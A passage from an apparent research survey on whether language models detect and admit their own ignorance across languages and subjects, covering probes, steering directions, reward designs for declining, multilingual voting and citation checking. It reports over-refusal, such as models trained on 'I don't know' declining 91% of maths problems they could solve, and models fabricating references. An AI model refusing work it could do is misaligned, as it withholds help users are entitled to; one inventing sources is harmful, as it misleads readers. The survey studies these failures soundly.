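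The 76% accuracy at layer 4 is suspicious because it is already about 70% of the way from chance to the accuracy at layer 18, although such an early layer has probably done little to recall facts. The questions about invented things have a more obvious weakness, because in five sixths of that test GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions while the answerable ones came from existing collections. A probe could therefore partly be detecting where a question came from.

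Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the words alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did so for a well-known study by Marks and Tegmark, whose probes separate true statements from false ones. The wording-only classifier scored close to chance on most datasets. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the probes. The probes must therefore have used something other than wording. Xiao and colleagues report no such baseline for their questions, so it is unclear how far their accuracy exceeds what wording alone would give.

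### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To show that a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The best of these features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. The feature for unknown names was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

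Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and in one example the model refused a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the name.

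Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the model before post-training, and the same features controlled refusals afterward. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing sign of unfamiliarity instead of creating a new one. If developers trained that connection mostly on English examples, it could be weaker in Lao, but the experiments used English prompts, so they did not test this.

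They also found direct evidence that a model can leave information unused. After excluding every question that a Gemma model refused, they identified a feature that, before the answer began, distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 73%. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "Yes".

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) describes a similar mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025. In that model, refusing is the default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. If those features activate by mistake, the model invents an answer. This can happen with references. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper that he did not write, but it declined to name one by the less well-known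 Josh Batson.

Whether a model registers a name as unfamiliar is therefore a poor guide to whether it knows a particular work. In thinly documented fields, the greatest risk may come from scholars whose names the model recognises but whose publications it never learned. The misspelled "Michael Joordan" suggests the opposite risk in low-resource languages. If a famous name looks unfamiliar in Lao script, the model could decline questions it would answer in English.

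### A direction for declining

Itai and colleagues tested whether admitting ignorance is separate inside a model from refusing for other reasons. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. With 64 such pairs, they subtracted the average activations for real names from those for fictional ones. The result is a direction *r*, which they scaled to length 1 and added to the model's activations *x* with strength *m*:

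$$x' = x + m\,r$$

Adding the direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more often, and subtracting it did the opposite. Random directions had no clear effect. Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real names, so it increased over-refusal as well as honesty. Directions calculated from two unrelated collections of questions had weaker effects than those from matched pairs, which is further evidence that differences in style can contaminate such measurements.

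Itai and colleagues also found directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests overlap only slightly, with a similarity of 0.19 on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score within about 0.02 of zero. Even so, subtracting the harmful-request direction made the model invent an actress for a nonexistent film character it had previously said it did not recall.

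Llama 3 avoided many harmful answers in Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese but apparently never admitted ignorance in them. This could be because the two kinds of refusal rely on partly separate directions, and training extended only the first kind to those languages. However, Itai and colleagues tested only English, so it is unknown whether the direction for missing knowledge works in any other language.

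### Probes across subjects as well as languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, varied subject and language. They gave four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, short questions about places and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A small neural network then predicted from the model's activations whether each answer was right. The table gives averages for the four models, calculated from the published changes relative to English.

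| Subject | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Bengali | Detector AUROC, English | Detector AUROC, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 79% | 74% |
| Country of a place | 78% | 28% | 84% | 82% |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 83% | 82% |
| Science and mathematics | 61% | 42% | 80% | 66% |
| Humanities | 66% | 42% | 79% | 62% |

On questions about places, the models were almost two thirds less accurate in Bengali than in English, but the detectors worked nearly as well. Llama 70B, for instance, correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In such cases, its activations usually still indicated that the answer was likely to be wrong. This is good evidence for the uneven-expression explanation, or at least for the internal sign it requires.

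The academic subjects give much weaker support. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer less than the models' accuracy in these subjects too, but their comparison doesn't adjust for chance. Blind guesses get 25% of four-option questions right, and a useless detector has an AUROC of 50%. Measured from those levels, accuracy in science and mathematics fell by about 53% in Bengali and the detector's performance by about 47%. In the humanities, both fell by about 59%. The sign of ignorance therefore seems to weaken much less across languages for simple facts than for academic questions. The question format also differed, so the subject may not be the reason.

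These results came from detectors trained separately for each language and subject. When Datta and colleagues trained detectors on English alone, using the model's attention instead of its activations, the AUROC for capitals fell from 80% in English to about 56% in Bengali and 52% in Urdu. Training on all five languages raised it to 71% in Bengali and 67% in Urdu. Xiao and colleagues' English probes did much better in Khmer, perhaps because they used the middle layers. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer, where Xiao and colleagues found that transfer gets worse.

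In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on English answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and then applied them to Arabic answers to a different set of questions.

| Detector AUROC | Trained on Arabic, same test | Trained on English, same test | Trained on English, different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 78% | 78% | 64% |
| Aya 23 8B | 76% | 73% | 76% |
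| Qwen2.5 14B | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 63% | 67% |
| ALLaM 7B | 65% | 51% | 58% |
| SILMA 9B | 79% | 43% | 58% |

The English detectors were no better than chance on the same Arabic questions for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built mainly for Arabic, although Arabic detectors worked for both. So a detector may fail to transfer because the information is arranged differently, as in language B above, rather than because it is missing.

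High scores can also mislead. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, reports AUROCs of 88% to 99% for probes trained on English or Hindi and tested on a mixture of the two. But the scoring marked only 3% of Qwen2.5's Hindi answers as correct, compared with 82% in English, even though the models had a passage containing the answer. Mistral's Hindi figure was below 1%, or at most 22 answers. The scoring compared words with a reference answer, so a correct English reply to a Hindi question would count as wrong. Datta and colleagues found that models often reply in English unless told otherwise. If that happened here, the probes may partly have detected the language of the reply.

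*MultiHaluDet* (2026) covers French, Bangla and Amharic, but it translated both the questions and the answers from English and kept the English labels. So it tests whether a model's activations reveal an error in text someone else translated, not whether the model registers its own ignorance in Amharic.

### How far a probe's result carries

A probe that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes for unanswerable questions in six models. The probes had an AUROC of 77% to 97% when transferred between two sets of mathematics problems, and 66% to 94% when transferred between mathematics and questions about a text, depending on the model and layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that were almost perfect on simple statements misclassified nearly every negated statement in some early layers, but this problem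 disappeared in the middle layers.

Training probes on more varied examples can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of falsehood sometimes failed on others, while a probe trained on all of them did well on every kind. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the style of language mostly did not affect probes, but changing the collection of texts did.

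None of these studies applied a probe to references. A detector trained on capitals or false premises might not recognise an invented article, particularly in a thinly documented field where the author's name is familiar. The studies also did not steer a model in Lao or Khmer. The evidence that models use signs of ignorance therefore comes from English, and the work on very low-resource languages shows only that a probe can detect a signal.

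Most of the multilingual results also come from older open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, released in about 2024. Qwen3-4B is newer but has only four billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot access the activations of closed models, so they cannot tell whether a model such as Claude Mythos Preview declines more reliably because it has a clearer internal sign of ignorance or because it was trained to use the same sign better.

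## How training could make admissions of ignorance consistent

Developers can try to make a model admit ignorance consistently in three ways. They can teach it to decline in English and rely on the behaviour transferring to languages like Lao. They can teach it separately in every language and subject. Or they can have it look up sources, so that it depends less on memory. Relying on transfer takes the least work, and the probe results give some hope for it, since a model seems to hold similar signs of ignorance in many languages. But researchers have hardly tested this approach on models' answers in languages like Lao.

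### How a model learns to decline

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of refusals. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model each training question 256 times. If none of the answers was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then trained the model to reproduce the edited answers, a method called R-Tuning.

This is a strict definition of ignorance. If a model has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the method would usually classify the question as known and train the model to answer it. A developer who wants a model to decline whenever it is probably wrong could instead mark a question as unknown if fewer than half of the answers are right.

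Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of English questions that the model answered from memory. The guessing rate, calculated from their scores, counts every question the model did not answer correctly as one it did not know the answer to.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 78% |
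| Examples with correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Examples with correct answers and "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 42% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 30% |

Training on correct answers alone made the model less accurate and stopped it from declining questions, probably because it was taught to state facts it had not learned. Adding examples of "I don't know" reduced guessing but also eliminated more than a third of the model's correct answers. The loss was greater in school mathematics, which the training data did not cover. The model solved 83.0% of the problems before training, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%.

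#### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning works without fixed labels for known and unknown questions. The model answers each question several times, another program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If *r* is the score of one answer, its *advantage* over the others in its group is

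$$A = \frac{r - \text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because declining scores 0, its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If declining also lost a point, it would have the same advantage as a wrong answer, and training would never favour it over a guess.

This reward reduced the guessing rate from 78% to 30% and hardly affected accuracy. It also avoided the collapse in mathematics, where the model declined only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%.

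The number of points for declining determines how confident a model should be before it answers, as the penalty does in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and declining earns *b*, a model with probability *c* of being right scores higher on average by answering when *c* − (1 − *c*) > *b*, or *c* > (1 + *b*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *b* in a test where the model also received retrieved text.

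| Points for declining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 6.1 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be true of invented references.

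The model trained with the neutral reward had its lowest guessing rate on MuSiQue, the benchmark where it knew least. It answered 8% correctly there and had a guessing rate of 17%, compared with 44% and 55% on Natural Questions. Before training, its guessing rates were 72% on MuSiQue and 88% on Natural Questions. This fits the prediction that penalties can make a model more cautious when it knows less. But MuSiQue is hard because its questions combine several facts, so this result doesn't show what would happen in a thinly documented field.

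#### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another kind of reward pays for accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

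The derivative of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the model does best by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the true chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence could teach the model to give absurd answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

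Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. Expected calibration error was 3%, compared with 37% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same. On six tests unlike the training data, calibration error was 21% against 46%, and AUROC was 68% against 50%. The training helped with new subjects, but the model's confidence was much less reliable there than on the original task. One of the six tests, SimpleQA, asks about obscure facts, but the published average combines its results with those from tests of mathematics, science and common sense.

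This reward doesn't teach the model to decline. A fabricated reference with a stated confidence of 0% loses no points, so developers still need to choose a confidence cut-off or rely on users to notice the number. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence with a similar penalty and has the same limitation.

No published study has tested any of these rewards in a low-resource language. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trains models to decline questions that involve time. Its stated limitations include using only English and only models of at most seven billion parameters.

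### Relying on transfer from English

Skills a model learns in one language often carry over to others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in eleven languages and reports strong transfer between high- and medium-resource ones. English was often not the best language to train in. Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker, and training directly in those languages helped more. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern for models that assign probabilities to a set of options, and finds that a small amount of multilingual data helps.

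Calibration seems to transfer less well than accuracy. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023) trained five models on English questions and tested them in twelve languages. The share of wrong answers was about 70% higher in the other languages than in English (an average of 56% against 33%), while expected calibration error was 145% higher (18% against 7%). For one model, mBERT, adding 1,000 examples from five languages to about 100 times as much English data reduced the average calibration error from 16% to 6%. A correction calculated from English questions alone reduced it almost as much, so the additional languages may not always be necessary. mBERT dates from 2018 and selects a passage from a text, so this may not apply to current models that answer from memory.

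Training can also damage calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became badly calibrated in low-resource languages that were absent from the tuning data. A developer who tested only in English could miss this.

#### Training on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues tried to improve transfer by training models to translate questions, without any examples of refusals. The questions came from the English part of SeaRefuse, so some were about things that do not exist, but these were not labeled. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to translate the questions from Khmer to English, probes for false premises became 2.3% more accurate on average at the best layer, reaching 88% across languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on translation from Khmer to Thai or from Lao to English improved the probes in the upper layers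 by more than 10%.

The improvement in the upper layers is the more promising result, because those layers are closest to the model's output and probes had transferred badly there. Training on one language pair also helped with other languages. In Qwen2.5, Khmer–English training unexpectedly improved the probes' accuracy in Chinese. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* suggests that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards linked to the model's main languages, but this is only a hypothesis.

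These gains are in probe accuracy, not in the model's answers. Before training, the 7B model objected to under 1% of false premises in Lao, although its probes already worked fairly well in other low-resource languages. A slightly clearer internal signal may therefore not make it object more often. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the original questions after training and count the objections.

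#### Whether refusals carry over

Feng and colleagues ran the closest test of whether refusals carry over between languages. They measured *abstain accuracy*, the share of questions that a model either answers correctly or declines when its answer would have been wrong. One of their comparison methods relied on instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. With this method, GPT-4's abstain accuracy on encyclopedic questions was 79% in high-resource languages and 47% in low-resource ones.

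This could reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to transfer. A model that never declines to answer has an abstain accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. If GPT-4 knew 79% of the answers in high-resource languages and 47% in low-resource ones, it would get these scores by answering every question, and its guessing rate would be 100% in both groups.

Newer models give a better result in Greek, which has far more text than Lao. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them in English, French and Greek. When the prompt allowed them to call a problem unsolvable, Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen3 identified the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages.

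The researchers also compared each response with a probe's prediction of whether the problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems, Gemma 4's responses matched the prediction 27% of the time in English and 29% in Greek under an ordinary prompt. When the prompt mentioned the option, agreement rose to 76% and 79%. The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the language. But an unsolvable mathematics problem contains the evidence that it cannot be solved, whereas a model asked for a source it doesn't know has to detect a gap in its own memory.

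### Making examples for every language and subject

If transfer between languages is too weak, developers can create training examples in each language, but they can't just translate the English ones, because the English labels record whether the model knows the answer in English. If a translated Lao example keeps the label "known", the model learns to answer a question it may get wrong in Lao, and training a model to answer questions it doesn't know the answers to seems to encourage guessing.

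The model therefore has to answer the training questions again in each language. Sampling 256 answers to each of 10,000 questions takes 2.56 million answers per language, or about 20 million for eight languages. Fewer samples would take less computation but make it harder to distinguish questions the model never gets right from those it occasionally gets right. Developers also need a grader that can recognise correct answers in Lao, or they will train the model to decline questions it answered correctly.

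The labels can become outdated during training. Wei and colleagues tried giving a full point for declining on every question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did not improve on the neutral reward. They attribute the result to the model's knowledge changing while the labels stayed the same. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by sampling new answers throughout training, though that requires a lot of computing in every language.

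The collapse in mathematics shows why the training examples also need to cover different subjects. If most of the refusals in them are for questions about provincial history, the model could learn to decline any question about the provinces, including their well-documented capitals. Each field therefore needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't. In a thinly documented field, questions it can answer may be hard to find, and checking the answers may require a specialist.

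### When the model knows the answer only in English

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 8 times in 10 in English and once in 10 in Lao. If it can use only what it recalls in Lao, it should decline, since it will probably be wrong. But declining withholds an answer that the model usually gives English speakers, and training it to decline in Lao would make that inequality permanent.

Wei and colleagues' reward would push the model in both directions at once. Suppose the model declines once in ten attempts in each language, and the other nine attempts are as follows.

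| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of declining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Lao | 1 | 8 | 1 | +2.7 | +1.1 | −0.5 |

In English, training discourages refusals and reinforces right answers, while in Lao it encourages refusals but reinforces the single right answer even more strongly. The model might learn to give the right answer in Lao if that answer turns up often enough among its attempts. However, it could just memorise that answer without learning to use its English knowledge on other questions.

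It would be better to teach the model to use its English knowledge first and decline only if that fails. Even when it has an English answer, it shouldn't always answer in Lao. If its English answer is right 80% of the time, and its translations of the question and the answer are each right 90% of the time, its chance of being right in Lao is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. It should then answer if the break-even point is 50% and decline if it is 75%, although at 75% it should still answer when asked in English. It could also give the Lao speaker the English answer with a warning that the translation may be wrong.

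Language models do not easily transfer facts between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued training a model on Persian text after removing every mention of certain people and things. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct Persian answer about them therefore had to draw on English text. The transfer score was 39.9%, not far above the 26.0% expected without transfer.

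Some training methods improve on this. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, got the most promising results by training on sentences that mix languages and by aligning words with their translations. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) combines similar alignment with training in cross-language reasoning. Across Chinese, Malay and Tamil, it increased the share of answers without invented content by an average of 38% for Gemma and 37% for Llama 3.1. Larger models and more training data alone left that share at 24% in low-resource languages, compared with 85% in English.

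A model that is better at using facts learned in one language to answer questions in another will face fewer questions it can't answer, so its fabrication rate can fall even if it is just as likely to guess when it doesn't know. Developers would still have to teach it to decline questions it can't answer in any language.

### Consulting other languages before answering

A model can also check its answers using other languages, without further training. Feng and colleagues had models propose an answer, write a paragraph of feedback on it in each of three languages, and then decline to answer if they judged the proposed answer false. The researchers chose languages similar to the question's language in grammar, sound, geography or ancestry, such as other South Asian languages for a question in Bengali. The table gives abstain accuracy on encyclopedic questions.

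| Language of the feedback | GPT-4, high-resource | GPT-4, low-resource | Aya 13B, high-resource | Aya 13B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the question | 73% | 61% | 51% | 55% |
| English | 79% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| Three random languages | 70% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| Three related languages | 79% | 68% | 63% | 64% |

Feedback in related languages worked best for both models in low-resource languages, and it improved on the best older method by up to 9.2% across all the tests. English feedback helped some languages much more than others. The models decided most accurately when the three pieces of feedback conflicted.

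Abstain accuracy can make these gains look more useful than they are. If Aya could correctly answer 36% of the questions in low-resource languages, it could score 64% by declining every question, the same score it gets with feedback from related languages. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* therefore needs to report the models' ordinary accuracy alongside each score to show how much users gain.

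Feedback can also be wrong. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding whether a model should use it. The model judges its own answer three times without feedback and three times with feedback in each language. The method then measures how far the judgements without feedback are from an even split, and how much the feedback changes them. If the change is larger than that distance in any language, the model follows the majority of all the judgements with feedback. Otherwise it ignores the feedback.

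With GPT-4o, the multilingual method's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages was 69% on encyclopedic questions and 72% on common-sense ones, compared with 66% and 69% for Feng and colleagues' method. The multilingual method prompts the model several times for each question, so it takes more computation than simpler prompting. A version that uses only the language of the question makes fewer requests but did worse in low-resource languages. With ChatGPT, asking for a confidence score did better than the full multilingual method on encyclopedic questions in low-resource languages (60% compared with 56%).

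#### Voting across languages

Multilingual Knowledge Abstention goes further by asking the question itself in other languages. In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) used software to translate each multiple-choice question into a set of six languages, such as English, German and French. A model answered all six versions, and the software translated the answers back. The method then chose the answer most similar to the others, or declined to answer if the agreement was too low. Each question takes six requests to the model and about a dozen translations.

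Duwal reports improvements of 71.2% in Bengali and 15.5% in English over the best model without the method, but declines of 24.6% in Yoruba and 11.6% in Japanese. The translation software was particularly weak in Yoruba. The test had only 200 questions in each language.

The Bengali result overstates how much the method helped. The best model without the method answered 24.5% of the questions correctly, about the same as blind guessing among four options, so the method mainly helped models that were failing the task in Bengali. Declining questions can also raise the score, which adds correct answers to justified refusals and multiplies the total by the share of questions answered, while the comparison score counts only correct answers. Gemma 2 27B, which had the best Bengali result with the method (42%), answered 15.5% correctly without it. If it had declined 40% of the questions at random,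 it would have scored (0.6 × 15.5% + 0.4 × 84.5%) × 0.6, or 26%, without any ability to recognise what it didn't know. Some of the improvement must therefore be real, but a large part could come from the scoring.

Voting can also remove correct answers. If a fact appears only in Lao text, the model may give the right answer in Lao and the same wrong answer in five other languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) addresses this with a prompt telling the model that the majority may be wrong and that some knowledge may be more common in particular languages. The prompt suits questions that the model can answer in only one language, but the model must judge which language to trust.

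All the tests of feedback and voting used questions with a fixed set of options. When asked openly for a reference, a model could instead invent a different title in each language. Disagreement between the languages would then be a good sign that the title is false, but agreement would be misleading if the model repeated the same familiar error in every language.

### Measuring unnecessary refusals

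A model that declines every request in Khmer avoids fabrication but is no use to people who ask in Khmer. Over-refusal can increase when developers adapt a model to a new language. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tested two versions of Llama, one adapted to French and the other to Greek. When the prompt allowed models to call a problem unsolvable, each version identified more unsolvable problems in its new language than in English, but also rejected more solvable ones. Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which already supported all three languages, also rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

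To detect this, evaluators need to report, for each language and subject, both the guessing rate and an *over-refusal rate*, the share of known questions that the model declines. A combined score can hide the difference, as in this invented example with 1,000 questions per row.

| | Known | Known but declined | Not known | Not known but answered | Over-refusal rate | Guessing rate | Abstain accuracy |
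|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 700 | 35 | 300 | 90 | 5% | 30% | 87.5% |
| Khmer, model A | 200 | 160 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Khmer, model B | 200 | 20 | 800 | 240 | 10% | 30% | 74% |

In Khmer, model A has a higher abstain accuracy than model B and invents far fewer answers, but it gives only 40 right answers, compared with model B's 180. Model B abstains about as readily in Khmer as in the English row, and its lower score comes almost entirely from more limited knowledge.

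Evaluators can test whether a model knows the answers to questions it declined by asking again and insisting on an answer, as Pan and colleagues did. They should do this in both Khmer and English. If the model answers correctly in Khmer, its refusal was unnecessary. If it answers correctly only in English, it failed to carry its knowledge over to Khmer, which needs a different remedy.

Estimating a rate of around 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 questions. A report that covers each combination of eight languages and ten subjects would need about 31,000 unknown questions to measure guessing rates and as many known ones to measure over-refusal rates. In thinly documented subjects, evaluators may have to accept less precise figures or combine similar fields.

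Refusal counts alone are weak evidence of whether a model admits ignorance. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four models refused medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English, German or Spanish. Some of those refusals may come from safety rules rather than ignorance. Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any language, which rules out over-refusal, but a model that guessed every time it didn't know the answer would also refuse none.

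### Looking sources up

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents or the web and giving the model what the search finds. For references, it has a clear advantage over training a model to recall more, because a search can confirm that an article exists. It can also find works published after the model's training ended.

But retrieval alone doesn't teach a model to decline. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B retrieved text without further training, its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%. It declined less often, so its guessing rate increased from 78% to 87%. Qwen2.5-7B benefited more, with wrong answers falling from 61.4% to 46.5%. Combining retrieval with the reward for declining worked much better for Llama, which then answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% wrongly, a guessing rate of 34%.

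Models with web search still invent sources. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited in answers to 100 Chinese and English research questions. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that they had never existed. The rate was 10.7% for the two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for the models that search more simply. Most of that difference came from Google's agent, which cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

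Most of these errors disappear when a model checks the web addresses before answering. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works and, if not, whether the Internet Archive has a copy.

| Share of dead addresses | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

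The models had to act on the checker's results. In preliminary tests, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the checker had rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because websites blocked it, though most of these worked in an ordinary browser. A working address shows only that a page exists, and the page may have nothing to do with the claim. A reference to a printed article may have no address to test.

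#### Where little is online

These checks are less reliable in thinly documented fields. If a provincial office in Laos takes a report offline and the Internet Archive never saved it, the checker will label the report's real web address as probably invented. A model that always followed the checker would then remove genuine sources, most often in fields with few archived pages.

Search also finds less in thinly documented fields. Even in economics, which has a large literature, GPT-4o with web search still gave references that don't exist. In a field with a few dozen papers, most of them only in print, a search will often find nothing. The model should then report where it searched and that it found no source, without concluding that none exists. Evaluators can measure this with a version of the guessing rate that counts how often a model cites a source after an unsuccessful search.

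Low-resource languages add further problems. *CCL-XCoT* reports that weak comprehension limits the benefit of retrieved passages in these languages. In the tests in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models often answered Telugu and Bengali questions nearly as well from memory as with retrieved documents. Searching in English as well gives the model more to read, but it can change the language of the answer. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) documents models switching away from the user's language when the retrieved passages are in another one. A Lao speaker could then receive a real source with an explanation in English.
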